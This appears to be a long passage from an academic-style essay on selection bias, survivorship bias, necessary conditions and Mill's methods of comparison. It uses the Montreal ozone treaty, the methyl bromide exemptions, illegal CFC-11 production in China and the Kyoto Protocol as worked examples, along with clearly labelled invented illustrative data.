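Survivorship bias is a related error that arises when some cases have disappeared before the researcher chooses which to study, so it can occur even when the researcher chooses well. Geddes gives the example of a military innovation in the sixteenth century. If stronger neighbours conquered every state that failed to adopt it, a historian who randomly samples eighteenth-century states will find the innovation in all of them and have no states without it for comparison.

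Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, call survivorship bias "related to but distinct from" selecting on the outcome. Their example is the theory that oil wealth helps autocratic governments stay in power. They argue that on the Arabian Peninsula, oil also influenced which territories became sovereign countries. Researchers who use a data set of all the world's countries therefore unintentionally leave out the territories that did not become sovereign, which can make oil seem to prolong autocracy when it does not. After correcting for this bias, Waldner and Smith find that oil has a negligible effect on how long autocracies last.

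Lists of treaties have a similar gap because they leave out negotiations that collapsed. Suppose that the 100 imaginary treaties came out of 150 negotiations, and that 40 of the 50 collapsed negotiations had no joint assessment. Then 16 of the 90 negotiations with an assessment led to a successful treaty (18 percent), compared with 4 of the 60 without one (7 percent). Assessments may well have helped governments to reach an agreement, but a researcher who examined only the 100 treaties would find a 20 percent success rate with or without an assessment and conclude that assessments made no difference.

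### Why successes can test necessity

Only a success without the factor can refute the claim that the factor is necessary, so successes are the right cases for testing that claim. Treaties that had the factor and failed are irrelevant to it. *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (Dion 2011), the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, uses this argument to defend many of the studies that Geddes and others had criticised.

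Dion points out that several writers had claimed that controlling labour was necessary for growth. One of them, Frederic Deyo, described the acquiescence of unions as a prerequisite for development in East Asia. To test that claim, it makes sense to look at fast-growing countries and check whether any of them had strong, independent unions, since slow-growing countries with repressed unions are irrelevant to it.

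Another of Geddes's re-tests shows the disagreement more clearly. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign military threats contributed to the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Geddes looked for the same pattern in nine Latin American countries, counting a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had either been invaded or lost territory.

| | Revolution within 20 years | No revolution |
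|---|---|---|
| Lost a war | 1 (Bolivia, 1952) | 7 |
| Had not recently lost one | 2 (Mexico, 1910; Nicaragua, 1979) | All other cases |

Geddes argues that the seven defeats without a revolution cast doubt on Skocpol's argument. Dion argues that they matter only if Skocpol meant that a threat is sufficient for revolution. If Skocpol meant that it is necessary, the question is whether Mexico and Nicaragua were threatened before their revolutions. Geddes allows that a looser definition might count them as threatened, but objects that it would also add dozens of years in which a country was threatened but had no revolution. Those extra cases would be evidence against sufficiency but not against necessity. Collier and Mahoney object instead that Skocpol had explicitly limited the argument to states without a colonial past, so none of these countries was a fair test.

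Other researchers have defended the study of positive cases. In *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, Ragin revives a method from early sociology in which researchers look for what cases with the same outcome have in common. Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz argued in 2000 that necessary conditions need their own statistical tests, which should start from cases in which the outcome occurred.

Mahoney and Goertz (2006) describe communication between statistical and case-study researchers as difficult and prone to misunderstanding, and this dispute is a good example. Geddes tested whether countries with more repression tend to grow faster, while Dion asks whether countries ever grow fast without it. Both can be right because they are asking different questions. In the imaginary population, a researcher who examines all 20 successes will find the four without a joint assessment and correctly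 conclude that assessments are not necessary, but would be wrong to conclude from the other 16 that assessments help.

### How many successes it takes

If every success studied so far has a certain factor, that supports the claim that the factor is necessary for success, but it can't prove the claim, because the next success might lack it.

The strength of that support can be calculated. Suppose that a share p of all successful treaties lack the factor. If a researcher draws n successes independently and at random, the chance that every one of them has the factor is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still believable at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

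p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With ten successes, for example, p is 26 percent. If 26 percent of all successes lacked the factor, ten chosen at random would all have it about 5 percent of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05.

| Successes drawn, all with the factor | Share of all successes that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single success shows very little about which factors are necessary. Even if 19 out of 20 successful treaties had managed without payments to poorer countries, the one a researcher happened to draw could still have had them. A fifth of the successes lacked a joint assessment, and a researcher would need to draw at least 14 successes at random to have a 95% chance of including one of these and so ruling out the assessment as a necessary condition.

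Dion gets more encouraging numbers with Bayes' rule. If someone initially thinks the factor is equally likely to be necessary or to be present in only half of all successes, one success with the factor raises confidence that it is necessary from 50 to 67 percent, and five in a row raise it above 95 percent. But this calculation considers only those two possibilities. If the alternative is that the factor is present in 80 percent of successes, one case raises confidence only to 56 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about 13 in a row, or about 29 if the alternative is 90 percent.

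The test requires even more cases if "necessary" allows for rare exceptions. Dion calculates that telling a factor present in 95 percent of successes from one present in 90 percent takes 52 successes in a row, all with the factor. It would be hard to name 52 environmental treaties that everyone accepts as successes.

All these figures assume that treaties are drawn at random, but people choose the ozone treaty because it is famous, and some of the proposed success factors may also have made it famous. Suppose only 10 of the 20 successful treaties involved public alarm. If 6 of those 10 become famous, but only 1 of the other 10 does, then 6 of the 7 famous successes involve public alarm. Someone who reads about only those seven will greatly overestimate how common public alarm is among successful treaties.

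Reading habits can have the same effect. Dion notes that Skocpol came to the French Revolution through the literature on political development in Western Europe, which already emphasised crises of the state. Likewise, someone who looks for successful treaties in books about trade sanctions will mostly find treaties with trade sanctions. Treaties are also not independent draws if the negotiators of one copied a clause from another.

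### Conditions that almost every treaty meets

A factor is trivially necessary if it is present in every success but also in nearly every failure. Such a factor passes every test of necessity but is not worth knowing about. Here are two invented factors for the same 100 treaties.

| Factor | Successes with it | Failures with it | Success rate among treaties with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators had interpreters | 20 of 20 | 78 of 80 | 20% |
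| Rich members paid poorer ones | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 50% |

Interpreters and payments look equally important if we study only successful treaties. When we include the failures, we see that a treaty with interpreters has almost exactly the same chance of success as any other treaty, while a treaty with payments has a much better chance. Knowing about the interpreters helps nobody, since negotiators would have hired them anyway.

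Failures can show that a condition is trivial, but not that it is unnecessary. Dion gives the example of American presidential elections. Oxygen is necessary for an election, but it is also present in years without one, so a test that compares election years with other years would reject it. The test would accept election-night television programmes, which appear almost only when there is an election, even though an election could take place without them. A researcher therefore needs successes to test whether a factor is necessary, failures to test whether it is trivial, and some knowledge of how it works to judge whether it is a cause.

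Whether a condition is trivial also depends on the cases and on the wording. Oxygen is a trivial condition for holding an election, but not for diving safely. "Some government led the way" is probably true of nearly every treaty, since somebody has to propose one. "The government of the largest producer demanded deep cuts" is true of far fewer, so American leadership on ozone is informative only when described that narrowly.

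### What fame does to the record

Adding failures to the comparison may not solve the problem, because researchers know much more about a celebrated success than about an obscure failure. Epstein and colleagues could find 26 variables for the ozone treaty because so many people had studied it. A factor may be missing from the record of a failed treaty only because nobody looked for it.

This can bring back the original error. In the imaginary population, joint assessments made no difference to the success rate. But if historians noticed 15 of the 16 assessments in the successful treaties and only 32 of the 64 in the failed ones, treaties with a recorded assessment would appear to succeed 32 percent of the time and those without one 9 percent. The useless factor would seem to more than triple the success rate. According to Dion, the error can also return once a first study has made a condition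 well known, because later researchers may innocently define it so loosely that all their cases meet it.

A one-sided literature also persuades readers through sheer volume. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal made this complaint about research on deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate. That research was biased towards failures, because scholars wrote about crises and wars and not about the attacks that never came. "The cumulative impression is overwhelming, and the mind tends to succumb," they wrote of one long book, in a passage that Collier and Mahoney quote.

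Many of the best-informed accounts of a success, such as Benedick's memoir of the ozone negotiations, come from people who helped to bring it about. These people know things that nobody else does, but they also tend to notice the effects of their own work. Diplomats whose talks collapsed have less reason to write about how skilfully they ran them. Skilful diplomacy will therefore appear more often in accounts of successes than in accounts of failures, even if it was equally common in successful and failed talks.

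A study's end date also matters. Geddes criticises the economist Albert Hirschman for ending a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after the rate had fallen from 33 percent to 5 percent and then risen to 10 percent. Hirschman suggested that politicians might be learning to control inflation, but it soon rose again. Collier and Mahoney defend Hirschman, who had also allowed for the opposite reading in a sentence that Geddes omitted when quoting him. Still, a historian of CFCs who stopped at 1982, after eight years of falling production, could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solving itself without a treaty.

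People who know how something turned out also tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The 2002 newspaper article that called substitutes for CFCs "readily available" is a likely example. DeSombre's point that the scientific uncertainty was comparatively easy to resolve is a fair description of what happened, but it too depends on knowing the result. In 1982 nobody knew that a hole over Antarctica would soon make the ozone loss so easy to measure.

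Hindsight makes the ozone problem look easy and exaggerates favourable circumstances such as cheap substitutes. The negotiators' memoirs exaggerate leadership and skill, and make the agreement look hard to reach. These distortions do not cancel out, because they affect different factors.

Researchers can partly correct for this by judging how hard the problem was from documents written before the result was known, such as cost forecasts from 1986, and allowing for the writers' motives. They would have to judge failed treaties from documents written at the same stage. Otherwise hindsight will make solved problems look easier, and unsolved ones harder, than they were.

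## Comparing outcomes within the ozone treaty

Researchers can find some of the weaker results they need for comparison within the ozone treaty. Governments tackled ozone loss in different years, for different chemicals and in different groups of countries, and did much better in some of these cases than in others. Much of the background stayed the same, including UNEP's role and, after 1987, most of the rules. Researchers can use the weaker results to refute claims that a factor was sufficient, which they cannot do with successes alone.

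### Vienna in 1985 and Montreal in 1987

The governments that met in Vienna in March 1985 had tried to agree on controls as well as research. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a general ban on CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side would have had to change almost nothing under its own proposal, because most of the first group already had the ban and the Community already had the cap. They left Vienna without agreeing on controls, but thirty months later the same governments agreed to halve their consumption of CFCs.

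Some things had hardly changed in between. A few companies still made most CFCs, nobody had finished substitutes for the main uses, and poorer countries still had no fund. At least seven things had changed:

- Scientists had reported the ozone hole.
- An international group of scientists had published a joint assessment.
- DuPont and the main American industry group had come out in favour of international limits.
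- American companies had come to expect strict rules at home.
- The Reagan administration had an economic case that the benefits of controls exceeded the costs.
- The proposal now covered total consumption, so each country could choose which uses to cut.
- The draft included trade measures and a ten-year delay for developing countries.

Any one of these changes, or any combination, might have made the difference, which gives 127 possible explanations. Several also influenced one another. For example, the ozone hole made strict American rules more likely, and the prospect of those rules helped change DuPont's position.

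The comparison shows that neither a small number of producers nor American pressure was sufficient for binding controls, since both were already present in 1985, when no such controls were agreed. The United States had been calling for an international aerosol ban since 1983.

### The same limits in different industries

The 1987 treaty set one combined limit for the five main CFCs. Industries responded to it very differently, and Falkner finds little in the treaty's design to explain why.

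Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. World consumption fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, even though CFC-113 had looked like the hardest of the main CFCs to give up. Chemical companies had warned that a replacement would be difficult to find, and the US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. But AT&T and Petroferm announced a cleaner made from natural products, and other firms redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning.

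The chemical companies were more confident about replacing refrigerants. But the refrigeration and air-conditioning industry increased its use of ozone-depleting substances from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 tonnes in 1990.

Falkner's explanation is that cleaning was a small part of the cost of a circuit board and that electronics firms did not depend on chemical companies for new ideas. Refrigerator makers worked closely with their suppliers and waited for them to find a substitute. The machines probably mattered too, because a factory can change its cleaning fluid without changing its product, while a refrigerant has to suit the compressor.

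Good substitutes are not always necessary for ending production of an ozone-depleting chemical. Developed countries stopped making halons at the end of 1993, before good substitutes existed and two years before they stopped making CFCs. They had large stocks of halons, and they had been releasing far more in tests and leaks than in putting out fires. By recycling the stocks and wasting less, they could manage without new production.

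### Methyl bromide and its exemptions

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers put into the soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992. In 1997 they agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, apart from quarantine treatments and similar uses. A UNEP assessment in 1995 estimated that ending its use by 2001 would cut the cumulative excess of ozone-destroying chlorine by 13 percent, more than any other remaining step.

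The parties also allowed exemptions for "critical uses" of methyl bromide, on easier terms than for CFCs. To keep using a CFC after the deadline, a country had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it had to show that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The use also had to be one whose loss would cause "a significant market disruption", but the applicant government judged that itself.

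In 2003 the parties withheld the exemptions the United States wanted. The American delegation warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" on which its international cooperation depended. The parties held a special meeting in 2004, and the exemptions began the following year. The table shows the amounts the parties approved for developed countries, according to *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

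| Year | United States (tonnes) | European Community (tonnes) | All developed countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 4,393 | 16,050 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 689 | 9,161 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 0 | 5,255 |
| 2012 | 994 | 0 | 1,261 |
| 2016 | 235 | 0 | 270 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The United States used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, and its exemption for 2005, the year use was supposed to end, was 38 percent of that amount. The American share of all exemptions rose from 60 percent in 2005 to 81 percent in 2009. The exemptions could be very specific. A decision of July 2005, reproduced in UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2005), lists 437 tonnes for American field peppers, 41 tonnes for dry-cured ham and 2 tonnes for Canadian pasta factories.

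The sociologist Brian Gareau attributes the delay to economic interests and to the wording of the exemption. CFC makers could hope to sell the replacements, but methyl bromide makers had none to sell. Some of them sat on the treaty's expert committee on methyl bromide, where they fought the finding that alternatives existed. American strawberry growers feared losing sales to China and Europe, and the phrase "market disruption" allowed their government to cite the losses of particular growers as grounds for an exemption. In 2003 the committee reported that growers had workable alternatives for all strawberry and tomato production. The United States replied with site-specific studies, some of which the California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund.

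A rival explanation is that methyl bromide was harder to replace. It killed many kinds of pests, whereas an alternative might work only in some soils, and each new pesticide needed official approval. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that chemical companies could not foresee effective chemical substitutes for all uses in the near term, and that growers might have to accept more expensive and less effective treatments. Local rules could also prevent growers from using alternatives. According to TEAP, concern about groundwater kept a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada from using any of the main alternative fumigants.

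The companies had a motive to say this, and the CFC industry made a similar claim in 1986, shortly before it found substitutes. The European Community's record also supports Gareau's view, because Spain and Italy grow strawberries too, yet the Community needed no exemptions after 2008. The stocks support it as well, since American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the whole American exemption for the following year.

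But protection of growers cannot easily explain why the American exemptions fell every year and ended after 2016, since foreign competition continued. The decline looks more like growers adopting alternatives as these became practical. This evidence is imperfect because growers could also draw on the stocks, so exemptions could fall faster than use.

CFC-113 also poses a problem for Gareau's account. Its makers had no ready replacement to sell either, yet consumption more than halved in four years. The producers' lack of a substitute was therefore not enough to cause delay. The cost to users probably mattered more, and a strawberry grower could lose a crop if a treatment failed.

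The phase-out of methyl bromide was late, but it did not fail. By 2024 Canada was the only developed country still asking for an exemption, for 2.85 tonnes at the nursery on Prince Edward Island. According to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025), Canada's pesticide regulator has since cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting. Methyl bromide therefore counts as a failure if the outcome is defined as meeting the 2005 deadline, but as a success if it is defined as eventually ending the exemptions.

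### HCFCs and nitrous oxide

HCFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and foams. They also destroy ozone, but the 1987 treaty left them out because they do so only about 2 to 10 percent as effectively as CFCs. As early as 1988, scientists warned that HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, might soon become unacceptable. Governments and companies wanted a quick replacement for CFCs and, in Falkner's account, largely ignored such warnings.

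In 1992 the parties set 2030 as the end date for HCFCs in developed countries, 34 years after the end date for CFCs. They also required a 99.5 percent cut by 2020. The slower schedule was partly reasonable, since HCFCs do less harm and had made it easier to give up CFCs quickly.

The politics had changed too. DuPont had invested in HCFCs and in HFCs, which do not destroy ozone, while the British company ICI had moved more decisively into HFCs. European governments except France now argued for early limits on HCFCs, and the United States was more cautious. DuPont and the US government had both helped bring about the CFC limits, but they were in less of a hurry over HCFCs. "Industry's commercial interest" is therefore too vague to be a success factor, because a company's interest depends on which product it expects to sell.

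The treaty does not limit nitrous oxide. Most human emissions of the gas come from farming, where soil bacteria produce it from fertiliser and manure. In 2009 A. R. Ravishankara and two colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration calculated that nitrous oxide had become the human emission most damaging to the ozone layer, largely because CFC emissions had fallen so far. The official scientific assessment of 2022 lists rising nitrous oxide among the heightened concerns for ozone this century.

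The treaty does not control nitrous oxide, though the parties could add it by amendment. Universal membership, expert panels and a fund are therefore not sufficient to bring every important ozone-depleting gas under control. But nitrous oxide also differs from CFCs in other ways. It comes from millions of farms, and the world cannot give up nitrogen fertiliser as it gave up CFCs in spray cans. Climate treaties already cover nitrous oxide as a greenhouse gas. The 2018 assessment, also on NOAA's website, projected only a "small-to-modest" benefit for ozone from reducing it.

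It is therefore debatable whether nitrous oxide is a negative case, one where the outcome was possible but did not occur. If the parties never seriously considered controlling it, the lack of controls is weak evidence about which factors make controls succeed.

### Developing countries before and after the fund

When the parties began negotiating the London changes, only three developing countries that used large amounts of CFCs had joined: Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela. DeSombre credits the Multilateral Fund with bringing in the rest, beginning with China and India.

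Governments made other changes around 1990 besides creating the fund. They decided to end CFC use in developed countries completely, so a country that stayed outside the treaty would have been building its industry on a technology that its richest customers were abandoning. The ban on importing CFCs from non-members took effect in 1990. The London meeting also changed the voting rule so that tighter limits needed a majority of both developing and developed countries. This gave governments less reason to fear that joining would lead to stricter rules being imposed on them.

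The fund is still the best-supported explanation for why China and India joined, because both had made money a condition. But not every CFC producer needed it, since Mexico made its own CFCs and joined without it.

The prospect of payments could also encourage production. Until 1999 developing countries could legally increase their use of CFCs, and their later ceiling depended on how much they used between 1995 and 1997. They could also expect the fund to pay for their eventual switch away from CFCs. DeSombre reports that China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's executive committee then stopped paying for such projects. So the fund could be necessary for near-universal membership and still, for a few years, raise production above what it would otherwise have been.

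Methyl bromide allows another comparison between groups of countries. Developing countries had replaced 91.5 percent of their controlled uses by their 2015 deadline. TEAP attributes this largely to investment projects, many of them paid for by the fund. Their exemptions for that year were 333 tonnes, compared with 16,050 tonnes for developed countries in 2005, the year of their own deadline. The difference may show the value of payments, but developing countries also had ten more years, during which growers elsewhere tested the alternatives.

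### CFC-11 after 2012

By 2010 every country had joined the treaty, and the deadline for ending CFC production had passed even for developing countries. CFC-11 still leaked from old foam and equipment, but scientists expected these emissions to decline gradually. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain such a rise, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

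Measurements in Hawaii pointed towards eastern Asia. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of the wind, to trace an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Too few stations exist elsewhere to show where the rest came from. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

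After China inspected factories and closed illegal plants, two papers in 2021 reported that emissions of CFC-11 had fallen. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly the average for 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, slightly below their level before the rise.

China was a member, trade measures were in force, and the fund had paid China to close its CFC factories. Illegal production still occurred, so these factors together were not sufficient to prevent it. The treaty's reporting system did not reveal it either, because governments supply the figures and none had reported the new CFC-11. Scientists took about six years to find it by measuring the air.

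The fall in CFC-11 emissions after 2018 is some of the best evidence in the ozone record about the effect of monitoring. The treaty's membership, trade rules and payments were much the same in 2019 as in 2017, but publicity and Chinese enforcement had changed. The market for foam chemicals could have changed too, but such a large drop so soon after the violations became public is unlikely to be a coincidence.

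Detection depends on a monitoring network that the treaty does not control. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing as monitoring shrank, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### The cases side by side

| Case | Few producers | Makers had a substitute to sell | US pressed for controls | Trade measures | Payments | Result |
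|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC controls, 1985 | yes | no | aerosols only | no | no | research and promises |
| CFC controls, 1987 | yes | expected | yes | agreed | no | 50 percent cut |
| CFC-113 in electronics, 1988–1992 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | use more than halved |
| China and India, before the fund | yes | expected | yes | yes | no | stayed out |
| China and India, after the fund | yes | expected | yes | yes | yes | joined |
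| HCFCs in developed countries, 1992 | yes | yes | cautiously | not yet | no | end date of 2030 |
| Methyl bromide in developed countries, 2005 | yes | no | no | yes | no | 16,050 tonnes exempted |
| Nitrous oxide | no | no | no | no | no | no controls |
| CFC-11 in China, 2013–2018 | unknown | yes | yes | yes | yes | illegal production |

The weaker results refute several claims of sufficiency. Having few producers did not guarantee binding controls in 1985 or that methyl bromide would be phased out on time. Trade measures did not guarantee that countries able to make their own CFCs would join, and trade measures and payments together did not guarantee compliance. The row for nitrous oxide does not refute any claim about the five factors, because all of them were absent.

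No row in this table combines all five factors with a poor result, so the table does not refute the claim that the five together are sufficient. CFC-11 comes closest, but the number of illegal producers is unknown.

The table can also mislead because it omits some differences between cases. CFC-113 and methyl bromide differed in who used them, how much a failed substitute would cost, and how easily a country could obtain an exemption, but their rows differ only in whether the United States pressed for controls. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that American pressure made the difference. Adding more columns would leave almost every case in a category of its own.

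The cases also influenced one another. The parties kept CFC makers off the first expert panels but found them helpful after admitting them, so they included methyl bromide makers from the start. Foam makers in China turned to CFC-11 partly because the treaty was reducing the supply of the HCFC that had replaced it. The parties also took up CFCs before methyl bromide, and if they began with the easier problems, later results would look worse even if no success factor had weakened. A feature that all the cases share, such as UNEP's secretariat, cannot explain why some went better than others, so testing its importance requires treaties that lacked it.

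## Comparing the ozone treaty with other treaties

Treaties on other problems can allow comparisons that the ozone record alone does not. For example, UNEP does not run all of them, and many have achieved little. But they differ from the ozone treaty in dozens of other ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affected the results.

### Agreement and difference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the best-known rules for such comparisons in 1843. His method of agreement is to look for what several cases of the same outcome have in common. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) illustrate it with four students who go to the school nurse. Two had eaten pizza and two had eaten french fries, and their drinks and desserts varied, but all four had eaten coleslaw, so by this method the coleslaw is the cause.

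Mill's method of difference compares a case where the outcome occurred with a case where it did not. The two cases must otherwise differ in only one respect. If a fifth student ate exactly what the first one did except the coleslaw, and stayed well, the evidence that the coleslaw caused the illness would be much stronger.

As Sekhon explains in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), the method of difference describes an experiment in which someone adds or removes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Nobody can do that with a treaty. Scholars who say they are using this method on countries are usually applying the method of agreement twice. They find a factor that all the successes share, then check that all the failures lack it. But the failures may have lacked other things too. Mill himself ridiculed the use of his methods on nations, writing that anyone who argued that a cause could not have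 made one country prosper, since another had prospered without it, "should be sent back to learn the elements" of an easier science.

Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists four assumptions researchers must make to apply Mill's methods to a few cases. The school lunch example shows how each assumption can fail.

- Causes always produce their effects. If bad coleslaw makes only half of those who eat it ill, a healthy student who ate some will wrongly clear it.
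- Nobody makes errors of measurement. A sick student who forgets having eaten coleslaw will also clear it.
- The outcome has only one cause. If the pizza and the french fries were both bad, that would explain all four illnesses, but the method would clear both foods because neither was on every plate.
- Causes do not interact. The coleslaw might harm only students who were taking a certain medicine.

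Lieberson considers these assumptions unrealistic for most social processes, and they are unrealistic for treaties too. Trade measures might raise the odds of success without guaranteeing it, and they might work only when combined with payments. Scholars also disagree about whether substitutes for CFCs existed in 1987.

Dropping the first assumption can reverse a conclusion. In Geddes's re-test of Skocpol's theory, only one of eight military defeats in Latin America led to a revolution. Sekhon points out that revolutions were still much rarer in the rest of the region's history. The same figures support Skocpol if defeat only has to make revolution more likely, although a difference in frequency does not prove that defeat was the cause.

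### Which failures belong in the comparison

*The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes that researchers count a case as negative, meaning that the outcome did not occur, only if the outcome was possible there. Without this rule, almost anything could count as a negative case. The United States in 1900 had no social revolution, but comparing it with Russia in 1917 would explain little, because nobody thinks the United States was close to having one. Similarly, no treaty limits volcanic eruptions, although large ones can put chlorine into the stratosphere. This is not a failure of diplomacy, because no treaty could have controlled volcanoes.

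Including cases where success was impossible can make a factor that has no effect look essential. Suppose that 10 treaties had a fund and 10 did not, and that five in each group succeeded. A researcher then adds 80 problems that no treaty could have solved, none of which had a fund. The success rate without a fund falls from 50 percent to 6 percent, and funds seem to make success about nine times as likely.

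The rule is harder to apply to cases where success was nearly impossible. Researchers have to judge what was possible without relying on what happened, or they can dismiss every failure as hopeless after the fact. That judgement matters for the negative case that writers most often compare with the ozone treaty.

### Ozone and climate

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. The United States signed it but never ratified it. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2008) asks why the Kyoto Protocol did so much worse than the ozone treaty.

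In a longer version of the article, Sunstein lists seven similarities between the two problems, among them that the gases stay in the air for a very long time, that rich countries caused most of the harm, and that the United States was probably the most important country in both negotiations. Grundmann adds that affected industries resisted regulation and that scientists wrote international assessments. None of these shared features can have been sufficient for success, including a joint scientific assessment, which climate scientists had also produced by 1997.

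The comparison also counts against explanations based on national character. The United States pressed for strict limits on CFCs but resisted them on greenhouse gases, and Britain did the reverse.

Sunstein attributes each treaty's fate largely to what the United States expected to gain or lose. The table shows the estimates he cites, in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal, 1990 dollars for Kyoto).

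| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with all parties complying | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal, with the United States acting alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto, with all parties complying | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto, with the United States acting alone | 0 | 325 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. The ozone problem was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by leaving the work to others, even though all would gain if all acted. Kyoto, by contrast, looked like a net loss for the United States even if every country complied.

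Both sets of figures were published too late to influence the talks, which weakens this evidence. The ozone figures come from a 1988 EPA report, published after the signing, and the Kyoto figures come from a book by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, published in 2000, three years after the negotiations. Sunstein gives better evidence on ozone when he reports that the president's economic advisers had reached a similar conclusion during the debate inside the Reagan administration. For Kyoto, the Senate had objected in 1997 to any treaty that would harm the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments.

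The high cost of the Kyoto Protocol also came partly from how negotiators chose to tackle climate change. Sunstein cites an estimate that worldwide trading of emission permits would have reduced the treaty's cost to the United States from $325 billion to $91 billion.

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who worked for the US government from 1992 to 2001, disputes the explanation in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), a reply to Sunstein. In his experience, no generally accepted cost-benefit calculation played a strong part in American climate policy. He blames the politics of the time, including a Congress and later an administration opposed to regulation. Such opposition cannot be the whole answer, because the Reagan administration also opposed regulation and still accepted the ozone treaty.

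Clarity does not explain the different outcomes of Kyoto and the 1987 ozone treaty, although *Lessons for COP30* (Earth.Org, 2025) names lack of clarity as a reason why environmental treaties fail. Kyoto set exact targets, such as 7 percent for the United States and 6 percent for Japan, while the ozone treaty was vague about money.

These are ten of the differences that writers have cited.

| Difference | Ozone | Climate | Cited by |
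|---|---|---|---|
| American costs and benefits | benefits far larger | costs far larger, on leading estimates | Sunstein |
| Who suffers | the largest user of CFCs expected serious harm | the two largest emitters expected less harm than India or Africa | Sunstein |
| Duties of developing countries | cuts after a ten-year delay | none under Kyoto | Sunstein |
| Scientific uncertainty | considerable | much wider, including possible tipping points | Magraw |
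| American politics | unanimous Senate approval | bitter partisanship | Magraw |
| Activities that must change | a small part of the economy | energy, transport, housing and farming | Grundmann, Magraw |
| Producers | five companies dominated | emitters in every country | Grundmann |
| Source of the gases | factories, so a ban was feasible | partly natural, so no ban is possible | Grundmann |
| Cause of alarm | one unexpected hole | many harms that scientists had long predicted | Grundmann |
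| Agreed finishing line | earlier levels of chlorine | no agreed safe level of carbon dioxide | Grundmann |

The difference in each row fits what happened, so these two cases give no reason to prefer one difference to another as the explanation. Ten differences allow 1,023 explanations if combinations are counted too, as with Vienna and Montreal. Some of the differences also help cause others. For instance, changing the whole energy system costs more than changing refrigerants, and politicians fight over high costs.

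The Kigali amendment, a third case, limits HFCs because they warm the climate, so governments can agree to binding limits even when the threat is to the climate. HFCs have much the same uses as CFCs, which makes it more likely that the kind of product affects whether governments accept limits. But the governments at Kigali were amending a treaty that already had universal membership and a fund, and those advantages may be why they agreed.

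Kyoto is also a doubtful negative case. Sunstein quotes Benedick, the American ozone negotiator, as writing that everyone knew in 1997 that the United States "could never join the Protocol as drafted". If Benedick is right, the United States could not have joined that treaty, so its failure to join cannot show which missing factor would have led it to do so. It may well have been able to join a different climate treaty. It later joined the Paris Agreement, although *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that its withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

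### Combinations in a truth table

Researchers who compare more than two treaties can look for combinations of factors. Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) for this purpose in 1987. QCA allows an outcome to have several causes and those causes to interact, so it drops two of the assumptions that Lieberson criticised.

The researcher first records which factors each case has, then lists every combination of factors in a truth table. Here is one for 12 invented treaties.

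| Good knowledge | Trade measures | Payments | Treaties | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | 3 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | unknown |
| no | yes | no | 0 | unknown |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | no | 2 | 0 |

The top two rows can be combined, because all the treaties in them succeeded and the rows differ only in payments. Payments made no difference in these rows, so the recipe for success is good knowledge together with trade measures.

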